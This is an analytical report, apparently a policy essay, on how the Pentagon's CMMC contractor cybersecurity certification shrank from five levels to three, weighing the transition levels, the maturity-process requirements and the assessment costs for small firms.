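# Why the Pentagon's contractor cybersecurity certificate (CMMC) went from five levels to three

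## Background: the contractor security problem and the five original levels

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is how the US Department of Defense (DoD), which some documents since September 2025 call the Department of War, checks that its contractors protect sensitive unclassified information on their own computer networks. A company that wants a contract must first show that it meets the security level the contract requires. DoD published the first version, CMMC 1.0, in January 2020. It had five levels, most of which required a company to prove both that it had certain security measures in place and that those measures had become a settled part of how it worked. On 4 November 2021, DoD announced CMMC 2.0, which had three levels tied to existing federal standards, and it later made that version law.

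The Pentagon wrote five levels for CMMC, spent most of a year reviewing them and kept three. Its reasons are relevant to anyone deciding how many levels a security scheme needs and what each one should add. RAND, a US research institute, has proposed five levels for protecting the weights of AI models, the learned numbers that make a trained model work.

### The companies and the information they hold

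DoD committed more than $420 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2020, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. The contracts cover purchases ranging from guided missiles to maintenance. The suppliers, together called the defense industrial base, range from Boeing and Lockheed Martin to very small firms.

Nobody seems to know exactly how many companies are in the Department of Defense (DoD) supply chain. DoD's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), the interim rule that wrote CMMC 1.0 into contracts, counts 220,966 and estimates that 74 percent of them are small businesses. DoD's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)* (2020), which set out the five levels eight months earlier, gives a figure of over 300,000. The lower count consists of 212,657 prime contractors, which deal with DoD directly, and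 only 8,309 known subcontractors. Yet for planning purposes, officials assumed about 100 subcontractors for every prime contractor. The likeliest explanation for the mismatch is that DoD could see very little of its supply chain beyond the companies it paid directly.

CMMC concerns two kinds of information that these companies hold. Federal Contract Information (FCI), the less sensitive kind, is non-public information that the government provides or a contractor produces for it under a contract. Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard. At DoD, it can include data on critical technologies and on the design and operation of weapons. Neither category includes classified information. DoD worried mostly about the accumulated loss of unclassified material, because an adversary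 that obtains enough of it can erode a US technical advantage.

### The rules that already existed

Contractors had security duties well before CMMC. Two standard contract clauses imposed them, one for each kind of information.

The clause for FCI dates from 2016 and is part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the federal government's purchasing rules. It lists 15 basic safeguards, such as verifying who is using a system, keeping out unauthorized people and updating protection against malicious code. DoD officials said a prudent business person would do these things anyway.

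The clause for CUI is DoD's own and is much more demanding. Contractors that keep CUI on their systems must apply NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with 110 requirements. These include multifactor authentication, encryption of CUI on mobile devices, and regular vulnerability scans. Contractors must also report cyber incidents and include the clause in any subcontract that involves CUI. DoD gave them until 31 December 2017 to comply. Contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products were exempt.

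DoD already required companies with CUI on their networks to meet all 110 requirements two years before CMMC 1.0 appeared. But neither clause provided for DoD to verify compliance before awarding a contract.

### Why DoD stopped trusting self-attestation

DoD relied on self-attestation instead of checking compliance. By submitting an offer, a company attested that it would implement the NIST standard. It then wrote a system security plan describing how it met each requirement. For any requirement it did not meet, it wrote a plan of action describing how and when it would fix the gap.

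The clause set no enforceable deadline for closing the gaps. A company could therefore receive, store and share CUI without important protections and still comply with the clause, as long as it described the missing protections in its paperwork and promised to add them. The Department of Defense acknowledged this in the interim rule and gave it as one reason the existing arrangement was unacceptable.

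There was also direct evidence that contractors were falling short. At the request of the Secretary of Defense, DoD's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examined contractors' networks and published its results in July 2019 in *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks*. The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had DoD contracts worth at least $1 million. Seventeen dropped out because their contract had expired or involved no CUI, or because they kept the CUI only on government systems. The auditors assessed the remaining nine, plus a tenth they had visited for an earlier audit.

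Eighteen months after the deadline, they found deficiencies at all nine. Most were elementary, such as missing multifactor authentication, weak passwords, unfixed known vulnerabilities, poorly protected CUI on removable media, and accounts that did not lock after repeated failed logins.

The auditors' sample of nine companies was very small and not statistical, so it cannot be used to estimate a compliance rate for the whole industrial base. The findings about DoD itself are stronger because they describe how its contracting offices worked. Those offices had no process for verifying that a contractor's network met the NIST requirements, and they did not always know which contracts involved CUI. In the interim rule a year later, DoD said that about 39,000 companies a year received contracts with the CUI clause, but it still could not estimate how many of them ever handled any CUI.

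The auditors also reported that 126 contractors had notified DoD of 248 security incidents between March 2015 and June 2018. The figure is hard to interpret because it includes stolen laptops and accidental disclosures as well as intrusions, and covers only what contractors noticed and reported.

The auditors wanted DoD to require passwords of at least 15 characters and to have accounts lock after 15 minutes of inactivity. The office of DoD's Chief Information Officer refused, saying the federal regulation on CUI prohibited such requirements. The auditors read the regulation as allowing DoD to demand more where there was good reason to. The disagreement anticipated a later problem, because within months DoD was drafting a model with dozens of requirements that went beyond the NIST standard.

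### What Congress asked for

Congress also required the Secretary of Defense to develop a "consistent, comprehensive framework" for the cybersecurity of the industrial base by 1 February 2020. This requirement, section 1648 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020, became law on 20 December 2019 and appears as a note in the US Code's *Defense Information Assurance Program* (2019). The framework had to identify unified standards, ratings, third-party certifications or other requirements for assessing individual contractors, and to define the responsibilities of prime contractors and subcontractors.

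Section 1648 required DoD to have a framework and to consider grading its requirements, but it did not specify a number of levels, and DoD chose five. Graded requirements appear in a separate list of matters that the Secretary had to "consider", along with tailoring requirements for small and medium-sized contractors and third-party certification, with CMMC as an example. DoD's interim rule overstates this a little when it describes section 1648 as a direction to develop a risk-based framework "such as CMMC".

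Section 1648 also required the framework to include quantitative measures of how well it stopped the theft of CUI over time. Two years later, GAO found that DoD had still not developed measures of outcomes, such as reduced risk to sensitive information. Without them, nobody could use data to show whether five levels protected CUI better or worse than three would.

### How the model grew and shrank in 2019

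The model was nearly finished by the time the act passed. DoD had begun work on it in 2019 with Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, and released three drafts for public comment between September and December of that year.

The first of them, draft 0.4, came out on 4 September 2019. GAO counts 380 practices in it, a practice being a single security measure that a contractor must carry out. The counts in the Department of Defense's (DoD's) own briefing slides, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)* (2019), add up to 370. DoD described most levels by the kind of attacker they should withstand, from unskilled at Level 2 to moderately skilled at Level 3, advanced at Level 4 and the most advanced at Level 5. By January 2020 the descriptions focused more on the kind of information at stake, and only the purposes of Levels 4 and 5 mentioned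 attackers.

Draft 0.6 followed on 7 November, according to *DoD Releases Version 0.6 of Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification* (2019), a post on the law firm Covington & Burling's blog, Inside Government Contracts. Draft 0.7, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)* (2019), was dated 6 December and was down to 173 practices. The final version, dated 30 January 2020, two days before Congress's deadline, had 171.

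Program officials told GAO they had received over 2,500 comments on the drafts and had cut the model heavily in response. One comment came from the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, which hoped DoD would "aggressively pare down" the requirements. Large contractors also told GAO that DoD had listened.

The public comments surely explain part of the reduction from 380 practices to 171, but they can't explain all of it. In the slides for draft 0.4, DoD warned that it expected to make the model smaller and asked readers what to remove. The slides also show that the previous revision, 0.3, had only 140 practices. DoD then added 230 more from industry standards and other sources for draft 0.4. The final model was somewhat larger than revision 0.3, so the reduction mostly reversed an expansion from a few months earlier.

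The largest cuts were at Levels 2 and 4, the two levels that DoD later abolished. Level 2 went from 115 new practices to 55, and Level 4 from 95 to 26.

### The five levels

The table shows CMMC 1.0 as the Department of Defense published it in January 2020. An advanced persistent threat is a skilled and well-resourced attacker, typically a state, that pursues a target over time. A maturity process is a requirement for how firmly a company has embedded its security practices, for instance through written policies, plans and reviews. The last column gives the total number of processes required at each level.

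| Level | Name | Information or threat addressed | New practices | Running total | Maturity processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic cyber hygiene | FCI | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| 2 | Intermediate cyber hygiene | Transition step towards protecting CUI | 55 | 72 | 2 |
| 3 | Good cyber hygiene | CUI | 58 | 130 | 3 |
| 4 | Proactive | CUI, against advanced persistent threats | 26 | 156 | 4 |
| 5 | Advanced/progressive | CUI, against advanced persistent threats | 15 | 171 | 5 |

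DoD sorted the practices into 17 subject areas, called domains. The access control domain shows how the requirements increased by level. A Level 1 company had to limit its systems to authorized users. At Level 2 it also had to limit failed login attempts, and at Level 3 it had to encrypt remote sessions. Level 4 added restrictions on remote access based on factors such as the time of day and the user's location. At Level 5 the company also had to address the risk from unidentified wireless access points on its network.

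The maturity processes applied to each domain separately, so there were more requirements than the last column suggests. A Level 3 company had to meet 51 process requirements, three in each of 17 domains, on top of its 130 practices.

The levels were cumulative, so a company at Level 3 also had to meet all the practice and process requirements of Levels 1 and 2. Its certificate reflected the lower of its practice and process levels, so a company with all the practices of Level 3 but only the processes of Level 2 would get a Level 2 certificate. A company could, however, seek certification for just one segment of its network and keep its CUI there, without bringing every office computer up to the same standard.

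Of the 171 practices, 110 came from requirements that contractors already had, and the other 61 came from other standards and from suggestions by industry and DoD. The existing requirements were spread over the first three levels: 17 at Level 1, another 48 at Level 2 and the last 45 at Level 3. Level 3 was thus the lowest level at which a company met all of NIST SP 800-171, and the lowest that DoD considered good enough for CUI.

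Official documents sometimes describe Level 1 as 15 requirements and sometimes as 17, but the content is the same. The Federal Acquisition Regulation has 15 basic safeguards, which correspond to 17 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. The counts differ because NIST splits a single safeguard on physical access into three requirements: escorting visitors, keeping logs of who enters, and controlling devices such as keys. CMMC 1.0 uses NIST's count of 17, and the interim rule uses the contract clause's count of 15.

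### An outside assessor for every certificate

The biggest change was that a company could no longer vouch for its own security. Every CMMC 1.0 certificate, even at Level 1, required an assessment by a third-party assessor, a private organization accredited to certify contractors. A new non-profit, founded in January 2020, was to accredit and oversee these assessors.

DoD turned to private assessors because it could not do all the assessments itself. Its own specialists expected to carry out about 110 in-depth assessments a year under the existing NIST standard. Certificates lasted three years, so covering some 220,000 companies would have required more than 70,000 assessments a year.

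A company first assessed itself and then hired an assessor, who reviewed documents, interviewed staff or ran tests, and marked each practice and process as met, not met or not applicable. A single "not met" was enough to deny the certificate. Companies could no longer use plans of action to promise fixes later, because DoD had designed CMMC 1.0 to end that practice. A company needed its certificate by the contract award. DoD had considered requiring it with the offer, but feared that companies would not have enough time to get one. It had also considered waiting until after the award, but rejected that because a winner that then failed to qualify could hold up the whole supply chain.

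Prime contractors also had to make sure each subcontractor held a certificate suited to the information it would receive. From October 2025, companies would need at least Level 1 for every DoD contract or subcontract, except for very small purchases and off-the-shelf products. DoD expected about 60 percent of small businesses to seek Level 1 and about 30 percent to seek Level 3.

GAO reported that DoD planned to include CMMC requirements in up to 15 acquisitions during fiscal year 2021 but included them in none, partly because of delays in certifying the assessors. Each assessment organization had to pass an inspection by DoD's own specialists before it could assess contractors. Because the five levels were never used in a contract, the case against them rests on the scheme's design and on what companies feared it would cost them.

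### From the interim rule to three levels

The main steps from the legal adoption of CMMC 1.0 to its replacement took less than fourteen months:

- 29 September 2020: DoD publishes the interim rule, which takes effect on 30 November. It draws more than 850 public comments, many of them about cost.
- 18 March 2021: DoD sets up a team to review how it is implementing CMMC. On 13 May the team presents eight recommendations to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and a group of senior officials then spends the summer and autumn on a revised plan.
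- 4 November 2021: DoD announces CMMC 2.0.
- 17 November 2021: DoD publishes the formal notice of the changes in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

The dates of the review come from *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Executive Steering Group and Working Group for Implementation* (2021), internal papers that the Department of Defense (DoD) later released. They show that the review began as an inquiry into implementation. The team was told to look at governance, accreditation and the barriers that kept companies from getting certified, and its written instructions do not mention the number of levels. But by November the officials had redesigned the model itself. In DoD's announcement, *Strategic Direction for Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2021), they said they wanted to simplify the standard, concentrate the most demanding requirements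 on the highest-priority programs, and tighten oversight of the assessors.

The notice came thirteen days after the announcement because DoD withdrew a first version, which it had filed on 4 November for publication the next day. *DoD withdraws the unpublished Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2021), by Covington lawyers in Inside Government Contracts, reports that DoD gave no reason for the withdrawal. Its summary of the withdrawn version lists the same main changes as the final one, so DoD probably wasn't reconsidering the three levels.

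In its notice of 17 November, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) 2.0 Updates and Way Forward* (2021), the Department of Defense (DoD) abolished Levels 2 and 4, which it had come to describe as transition levels that it never meant to assess. Old Level 1 kept its number, old Level 3 became the basis of new Level 2, and old Level 5 became the basis of new Level 3. DoD also removed all the maturity processes and the practices that it regarded as unique to CMMC. It no longer required every company to have an outside assessment. Companies at new Level 1 could assess themselves each year, as could those at new Level 2 whose contracts DoD did not consider a priority, while government assessors would handle new Level 3. DoD promised to lift its ban on plans of action, with enforceable deadlines, and raised the possibility of temporary waivers. Until the new rules took effect, it would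 not approve CMMC requirements in any solicitation. The two older clauses still applied, as did another part of the interim rule, which required any company that had to follow NIST SP 800-171 to have a compliance score, no more than three years old, on record with DoD before it could win a contract. Most companies would work out that score themselves, though DoD planned to assess about 200 companies a year at medium depth and about 110 in greater depth.

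## Levels 2 and 4: steps that no contract was expected to require

A transition level is a step towards a higher level, and buyers do not intend to require it in contracts. Reaching it helps a company see its progress and what to do next, but doesn't open up any contracts that were unavailable at the level below. When a contract does require a level, companies have a reason to reach it even if they don't find it useful, because they can't win the work without it.

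CMMC 1.0 included Levels 2 and 4, which no contract was expected to require, because it was a maturity model as well as a purchasing rule. In the model, the Department of Defense explained that a maturity model gives an organization a benchmark for judging its current abilities and setting goals for improvement. Extra levels can help with that, but a purchasing rule needs only one level for each set of requirements the buyer wants to impose.

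### Level 2 was a transition level from the start

DoD consistently treated Level 2 as transitional. It described the level as a "transition step" towards protecting CUI in the January 2020 model, and as an "optional intermediary step" on the way to Level 3 in the interim rule eight months later. In 2021, program officials told GAO that they did not expect to use it as a contract requirement.

Under the interim rule, companies without CUI needed Level 1, and companies with CUI needed Level 3 or higher. No kind of information required Level 2.

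Several Level 2 practices protect CUI, for example by controlling where it flows, limiting access to it on storage media, and screening people before they use systems that contain it. A Level 2 company would have had to show an assessor that it could do all this, even though it could not have held CUI under any contract with a CMMC requirement.

DoD also did little to prepare for Level 2 assessments. GAO reports that DoD issued guides for assessors on Levels 1 and 3 in November 2020 but mentions none for Level 2.

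### Level 4 became one later

The Department of Defense (DoD) gave the same reason for dropping Levels 2 and 4. On 5 November 2021, the day after announcing CMMC 2.0, it showed industry representatives a slide that described both levels as "Developed as transition levels and never intended to be assessed requirements". A backup slide labels each "Transition Level" and lists its assessment type as "None". The following week, a client alert from the law firm K&L Gates, *DoD Revamps Contractor Cybersecurity Requirements With CMMC 2.0* (2021), mentioned "previous DoD statements" to the same effect without identifying them. The firm may have meant these slides.

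The 2020 documents don't support this account of Level 4. DoD never described Level 4 as transitional in the model, and in the interim rule it called only Level 2 "optional". Under that rule, a company with CUI would need Level 3 "or higher" depending on how sensitive the program or technology was, so a contract could have required Level 4. Officials told GAO that Levels 4 and 5 had "not yet been finalized" and that they planned to add more requirements to both, including some from NIST SP 800-172, the supplement on advanced attackers. But GAO doesn't report them saying that DoD would not require Level 4.

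So DoD seems to have started calling Level 4 transitional only after deciding to abolish it. Officials may have always thought of it that way without writing it down, but the label looks more like a reason they found afterwards.

They could have cited a better reason, which was that Levels 4 and 5 overlapped. The Department of Defense (DoD) gave both levels in the model the same purpose of protecting CUI and reducing the risk from advanced persistent threats. DoD had dropped its 2019 distinction between the attackers that each level should withstand, so the levels differed only in degree. A Level 4 company needed a security operations center that could respond around the clock. At Level 5 it also needed an incident team that could investigate at any location within 24 hours. Level 4 required periodic red teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and Level 5 added unannounced exercises.

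These measures are all useful against a state attacker. But an official buying for a sensitive program would have had to choose between the two levels, and the model has no test for making that choice.

### The 16,334 firms

DoD's claim that it never meant to assess Levels 2 and 4 also conflicts with its own projections. In the interim rule, it estimated how many small businesses would seek each level over a seven-year rollout.

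| Level | Small businesses | Share | Who needed this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97,992 | 60% | Companies without CUI |
| 2 | 16,334 | 10% | Nobody |
| 3 | 48,999 | 30% | Companies with CUI |
| 4 | 33 | 0.02% | Some companies with more sensitive CUI |
| 5 | 33 | 0.02% | Some companies with more sensitive CUI |
| Total | 163,391 | 100% | |

DoD added that every business in the projection would have to renew its certificate every three years to keep working for the department. That makes no sense for the 16,334 businesses at Level 2, which would not have needed the certificate.

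Why would so many small firms pay an outside assessor for a Level 2 certificate that no contract required? A few might have wanted to impress a prime contractor. Others might have wanted to rehearse for Level 3, where a single unmet requirement meant failing the assessment. But a company could rehearse more cheaply by assessing itself, and a Level 2 certificate would not have shortened the Level 3 assessment, which covered the Level 2 requirements again. Some firms would also have ended up at Level 2 after aiming for Level 3 and not meeting its requirements for planning processes.

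DoD probably didn't think through these motives. Its numbers look as if they came from a formula. Excluding the handful of firms at Levels 4 and 5, the projection splits firms 60/10/30 among Levels 1, 2 and 3 in every year, to within two firms. In the fifth year, for example, DoD put 21,245 of the remaining 35,409 firms at Level 1, 3,541 at Level 2 and 10,623 at Level 3. It apparently just assumed that a tenth of small firms would want Level 2. The Level 4 figure equals the Level 5 figure in every year, so DoD probably had no separate estimate of demand for Level 4 either.

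The projection is therefore almost worthless as a measure of demand, but it does show that in September 2020 DoD expected assessors to certify companies at Levels 2 and 4. For Level 2, the November 2021 wording, "never intended to be assessed requirements," is defensible if it means only that no contract would require the level. The word "None" on the backup slide is harder to defend.

### Were these the home-made levels?

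After the announcement, the law firm McGuireWoods offered a different explanation, which doesn't fit the figures from the Department of Defense's list of sources for every practice in the model. The firm wrote that Levels 1, 3 and 5 had been based on existing federal standards, while the CMMC program had written the requirements for Levels 2 and 4 itself.

Of the 55 practices that Level 2 added, 48 came from NIST SP 800-171. The other seven were custom practices, which appeared in neither the federal contract rules nor a NIST publication for protecting CUI. Custom practices made up 13 of the 58 added at Level 3, 15 of the 26 at Level 4 and 11 of the 15 at Level 5. Levels 2 and 4, which DoD abolished, therefore each had a smaller share of custom practices than the level above, which DoD kept in revised form.

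The explanation is partly true of Level 2. DoD invented the level's cutoff, though not most of its contents. Level 1 matched the contract clause for FCI, and Level 3 included the whole NIST standard for CUI, so each covered a duty that contractors already had. Level 2 included 65 of the 110 NIST requirements, and no regulation required those 65 in particular.

Neither Level 4 nor Level 5 matched an existing duty, so that can't explain why DoD dropped Level 4 and kept Level 5. DoD probably kept Level 5 because it wanted only one level for its most important programs.

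McGuireWoods also warned that contractors with CUI that were "previously required to meet Level 2 security practices" might face stricter rules under CMMC 2.0. No contractors fit that description, because the interim rule required at least Level 3 for CUI. If a law firm that advises contractors mistook Level 2 for a requirement, many small businesses probably did too.

### A machine shop that wants to move up

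Suppose a machine shop with 20 employees makes brackets for a larger defense contractor. Its order quantities and delivery schedules are FCI, and the shop is at Level 1. Now it wants to bid on a part whose drawings are CUI.

Under CMMC 1.0, the shop would need Level 3 by the time of the award, and could get there in two steps, starting with Level 2. For Level 2 it would add 55 practices, including vulnerability scans, tested backups and procedures for handling incidents, write a policy for each domain, and then pay for an assessment. A Level 2 certificate still would not allow it to receive the drawings under a contract with a CMMC requirement. That was reasonable, because Level 2 did not yet require multifactor authentication for ordinary network logins or encryption of CUI on mobile devices.

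To reach Level 3, the shop would add another 58 practices and a plan for each domain, with the resources to carry it out, and then pay for another assessment. The assessor would check all 130 practices and 51 process requirements, including everything the shop had already passed at Level 2. If the shop skipped Level 2, it would do the same work and pay for one fewer assessment.

Under CMMC 2.0 as DoD designed it, the shop assesses itself at Level 1 every year. The Department of Defense's *CMMC FAQs* confirm that a company with FCI but no CUI needs nothing more. To receive the drawings, the shop must reach the new Level 2, which consists of the 110 NIST requirements, 93 more than it already meets, and adds no maturity processes or custom practices. Every three years, it either assesses itself or hires an assessor, depending on the contract.

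A company that has met almost all of the requirements can still win the contract. *New Cybersecurity Standards Will Impact Defense Contractors in November*, a guide for employers from the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes a conditional status for companies that meet some but not all of the requirements. The company lists what it has to fix and commits to fixing it, although some requirements can't be put off. In its November 2021 slides, the Department of Defense suggested a limit of 180 days and a minimum score, and ruled out delays for the most heavily weighted requirements.

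In July 2026, DoD suspended the next phase of the rollout, which was to begin on 10 November and would have made outside certification mandatory for many more contracts. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) reports that government research had suggested the policy would drive many businesses out of defense work. During the suspension, DoD's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* allow program managers to require only a self-assessment, at Level 1 or the new Level 2. The shop can therefore bid with only a self-assessment for now, but it must still apply the NIST standard if it receives CUI, and the government may check selected companies.

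This may not last. In late October, a DoD task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to deal with the program's problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

### The case for a step in between

The main argument for old Level 2 is that it gave companies like the machine shop an official stopping place. Under CMMC 2.0, the shop must go from 17 requirements to 110 without one. Old Level 2 fell almost halfway between Levels 1 and 3 in number of practices, and it gave companies an order in which to do things. That order is valuable to an owner who has no security staff and doesn't know whether to start with backups or encryption.

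But a company can follow a sequence without buying a certificate for it. DoD could publish the old Level 2 practices as a suggested first stage, and a shop could work through them without hiring anyone to check. A certificate would add an assessor's bill before the shop had earned anything from CUI work. The conditional status under CMMC 2.0 is cheaper because it is part of an assessment the shop needs anyway, but it helps only companies that have nearly finished.

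Small firms kept complaining after CMMC went to three levels. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that DoD received more than 1,100 responses when it asked for comments on the program after the July 2026 suspension. More than half of the respondents supported the suspension, and critics said the program hit smaller businesses disproportionately hard. The complaints that SC Media describes are about burden and cost, and another level with its own paid assessment would increase both, so they aren't a clear sign that small firms miss the intermediate step.

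A middle level could also show the buyer a company's progress. In the interim rule, the Department of Defense said it wanted CMMC to "illuminate the supply chain". If the only certificates are for old Levels 1 and 3, a company one requirement short of Level 3 looks the same as one that has barely started working toward it.

But the interim rule already contained a finer measure. A company that had to follow NIST SP 800-171 would start with a score of 110, subtract points for each requirement it had not met, and report the result and the date it expected to reach 110. DoD estimated that the calculation would take half an hour. The machine shop could calculate the same score for its own use before it had any CUI.

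A score like this gives DoD much more detail than a Level 2 certificate would. But most companies calculate the score themselves, and DoD had created CMMC to get away from self-attestation. An outside assessor's certificate would have been more reliable, though only the firms that chose to pay for one would have had it.

The argument for Level 4 is that some programs may need more protection than old Level 3 but less than old Level 5. Level 4 would have added 26 practices to Level 3's requirements, instead of the 41 added by Level 5. Without it, DoD must either protect such a program too little or make its contractors pay for more protection than it needs. DoD expected costs to jump between Levels 3 and 4, so putting a program on the wrong side of that line could be expensive.

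This argument works only if officials can tell which programs belong at which level. Since DoD gave Levels 4 and 5 the same purpose, two offices with very similar programs could easily have picked different levels. The case for Level 4 would be stronger if DoD had kept its 2019 distinction between advanced attackers and the most advanced ones, and if it could tell which kind a program was likely to face.

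Old Level 2 had the same problem, because no kind of information was too sensitive for Level 1 but not sensitive enough for Level 3. When DoD decided in November 2021 to treat some CUI as more important than the rest, it kept the same 110 requirements for all companies at new Level 2 and varied who would check compliance.

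## Maturity processes: certifying how an organization works

Few companies stood to lose much from the end of Levels 2 and 4. The maturity processes mattered more, because Level 3 included them and every company with CUI would have needed at least Level 3.

Process maturity is how firmly a company has made a habit of its security practices. For example, two companies might both close the accounts of departing employees on time. At one, the only IT employee does it from memory. At the other, the personnel office sends a notice, IT follows a written procedure, and a manager checks the list of accounts every month. An assessor who looked only at the accounts would see no difference. But if the IT employee at the first company quits, old accounts may stay open for months.

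In the model, the Department of Defense used "institutionalization" to mean how deeply an organization ingrains an activity. It argued that deeper institutionalization makes the organization more likely to keep doing the activity well, even under stress.

### From software projects to security

The idea comes from software engineering. In the 1980s, DoD had trouble telling which contractors could deliver working software on time. The Software Engineering Institute, a research center that Carnegie Mellon University runs with DoD funding, developed the Capability Maturity Model to help. The model rated how a company managed its projects, on the theory that well-run projects produce better software. At the lowest of its five levels, success depended on the talent and effort of individuals. At the highest, called "optimizing", the company measured its own work and kept improving it. CMMC 1.0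 also had five levels, and DoD also called the processes at the top level "optimizing".

The institute later combined this model with related ones into Capability Maturity Model Integration. It also applied the approach to security in the CERT Resilience Management Model (RMM), which covers how to keep an organization running through cyberattacks and other disruptions. *CMMC Appendices* (Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 2020) lists both models as forerunners and traces each CMMC process to a particular part of RMM.

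CMMC's levels don't match RMM's, though. In RMM, setting a policy, making and funding a plan, and measuring the results all belong to one goal, having a managed process. CMMC drew on that goal for its processes at Levels 2, 3 and 4, and took only its Level 5 process from RMM's next goal, standardizing the work across the organization. So RMM provides no basis for placing a company with a policy but no plan at a different level from a company with both. DoD probably divided the material this way to fill its five levels.

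### What each process required

Level 1 had no maturity processes, because DoD accepted that a company might carry out the basic practices ad hoc. The requirements for Levels 2 and 3 are the clearest, because *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 3* (Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, 2020) contains a checklist of them for assessors.

At Level 2, a company had to set a policy for each domain, meaning a high-level statement from senior managers of what they expected. The access control policy had to state its purpose and scope, who was responsible for what, and any regulations that applied, and it had to direct staff to write procedures. Managers had to endorse the policy, send it to the people it affected, and review it periodically.

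Level 2 also required the company to write down how its staff carried out each practice. Almost any format would do, even a handwritten procedure kept at someone's desk, but the procedures had to cover every practice up to the level the company wanted, and staff had to follow them.

Level 3 also required a plan with a mission or vision statement, strategic goals, and a list of activities with due dates. The company had to assign money, tools and qualified people to those activities.

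At Level 4, the company had to check whether its security activities were effective by choosing measurements, comparing the results with the plan and correcting whatever had gone wrong. It also had to report to senior managers on a regular schedule and when events required it.

Level 5 required all relevant parts of the organization to follow a standard approach, although each unit could adapt it to its needs. Staff were to record lessons learned and keep the company's procedures in a shared library. This makes sense for a corporation with a dozen divisions, but a machine shop with 20 employees has no separate units to standardize.

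### How five processes became 85 requirements

Each process applied to each of the 17 domains, so the totals rose quickly.

| Level | What it added in each domain | Process requirements in total | Practices in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0 | 17 |
| 2 | A policy and written procedures | 34 | 72 |
| 3 | A plan with resources | 51 | 130 |
| 4 | Reviews of effectiveness | 68 | 156 |
| 5 | A standard approach across the organization | 85 | 171 |

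A company seeking Level 3 therefore had 181 items to prove, and 28 percent of them were about how it managed its security.

DoD seems to have done this multiplication without looking closely at the domains. Asset management, for example, had no practices at Levels 1 and 2 and only one at Level 3, which was to define procedures for handling CUI. A Level 3 company still had to meet three process requirements for that one practice: an asset management policy, written procedures, and a plan with staff and funding. The assessment guide puts all three under Level 3, so a company seeking Level 2 may have faced slightly fewer than 34 process requirements.

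The paperwork was lighter than the count of 51 suggests. The guide allowed one policy or plan to cover several domains, and an assessor might need to review a single plan for all 17 domains only once. A small company could have met all 51 requirements with one policy, one manual of procedures and one plan. The manual would have been the hard part because it had to cover all 130 practices. But the company still had to pass every one of the 51 requirements.

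### One missing plan

A company's certificate showed the lower of its practice level and its process level. Suppose the machine shop from the previous section has put all 130 Level 3 practices in place. It has a policy and written procedures for each of the 17 domains, and its security plan covers all of them except incident response. The staff know what to do in an incident and have rehearsed it, but nobody has set a budget or due dates for the work.

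The assessor marks one item out of 181 as not met. The shop's practices meet Level 3 but its processes meet only Level 2, so it can get only a Level 2 certificate and can't receive the drawings it needs for the part.

The owner could probably write the missing pages in a few days. But CMMC 1.0 didn't accept plans of action, so the shop couldn't win the contract by promising to write them. It would have received the same Level 2 certificate if it had written the pages but failed to set up multifactor authentication, even though an attacker would care about the missing authentication and not the missing budget.

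A strict rule stops companies from making up for poor management with good technology. Many would otherwise buy the technology and ignore the management, because buying a tool is easier than changing how people work. But DoD could justify failing a company over its plan only if the plan showed something important about the company's security.

### Would the certificate have shown that good habits last?

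The argument for certifying maturity processes depends on three premises:

1. A company is more likely to keep up its security practices under stress if they are part of its routine.
2. An outsider can observe whether they are part of its routine.
3. Different assessors will reach the same verdict on the same evidence.

The claim about stress is close to true by definition, since a routine is something people keep doing without special effort. It also addresses a weakness in certification. A CMMC certificate lasted three years, but an assessor who saw a safeguard working on one day had no direct evidence that it would keep working for the rest of that time. Written procedures help keep safeguards working when employees leave. If the shop's only IT employee takes another job, the replacement can read how to restore a backup.

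DoD needed evidence that practices had become routine, but at Level 3 it mostly accepted documents. Carnegie Mellon University and Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory explained in the guide why this evidence is weak: interviews reveal what staff believe, documents are "evidence of intent", and only testing shows what a company has or hasn't done. Assessors could also test the process requirements, but for policies the suggested test was to check how the company develops, reviews and approves them. A company could do all of that well and still forget to close old accounts.

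For access control, the guide lists 19 points for assessors to check across the policy, the procedures and the plan. None covers how long the company has worked this way. The closest are the requirements to review the policy and procedures periodically, but the guide doesn't set a period. A company could have hired a consultant to write all the documents a month before the assessment. They would have been in final form, as the guide required, and staff might have been following them, but they would have shown very little about what the company would do in a bad year.

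Assessing the practices could provide better evidence. For the basic practice of limiting access to authorized users, the guide suggests that assessors look at records of recently departed employees and a list of recently disabled accounts. Comparing the two would show whether the company had been closing former employees' accounts for months, including during busy periods. An assessor would learn more about the company's habits from this comparison than from its access control policy, and wouldn't need a separate maturity requirement to make it.

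Level 4's reviews would also have produced such records, since a company had to measure its activities and act on the results. But DoD expected almost no small businesses to go beyond Level 3, so nearly all of those that handled CUI would have had to prove that they had a plan but not that they checked whether it worked.

It was also doubtful that assessors would reach consistent verdicts. Companies that carry out cybersecurity assessments told GAO that two assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. They were talking about the whole scheme, but the process requirements left especially wide room for judgment. An assessor had to decide whether staff had "appropriate" skills and whether the "relevant" stakeholders had taken part. The guide illustrates many practices with short worked examples, such as an administrator who sets computers to end a session after an hour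 of inactivity, but it gives none for the access control policy, procedures and plan.

### Do mature companies have fewer breaches?

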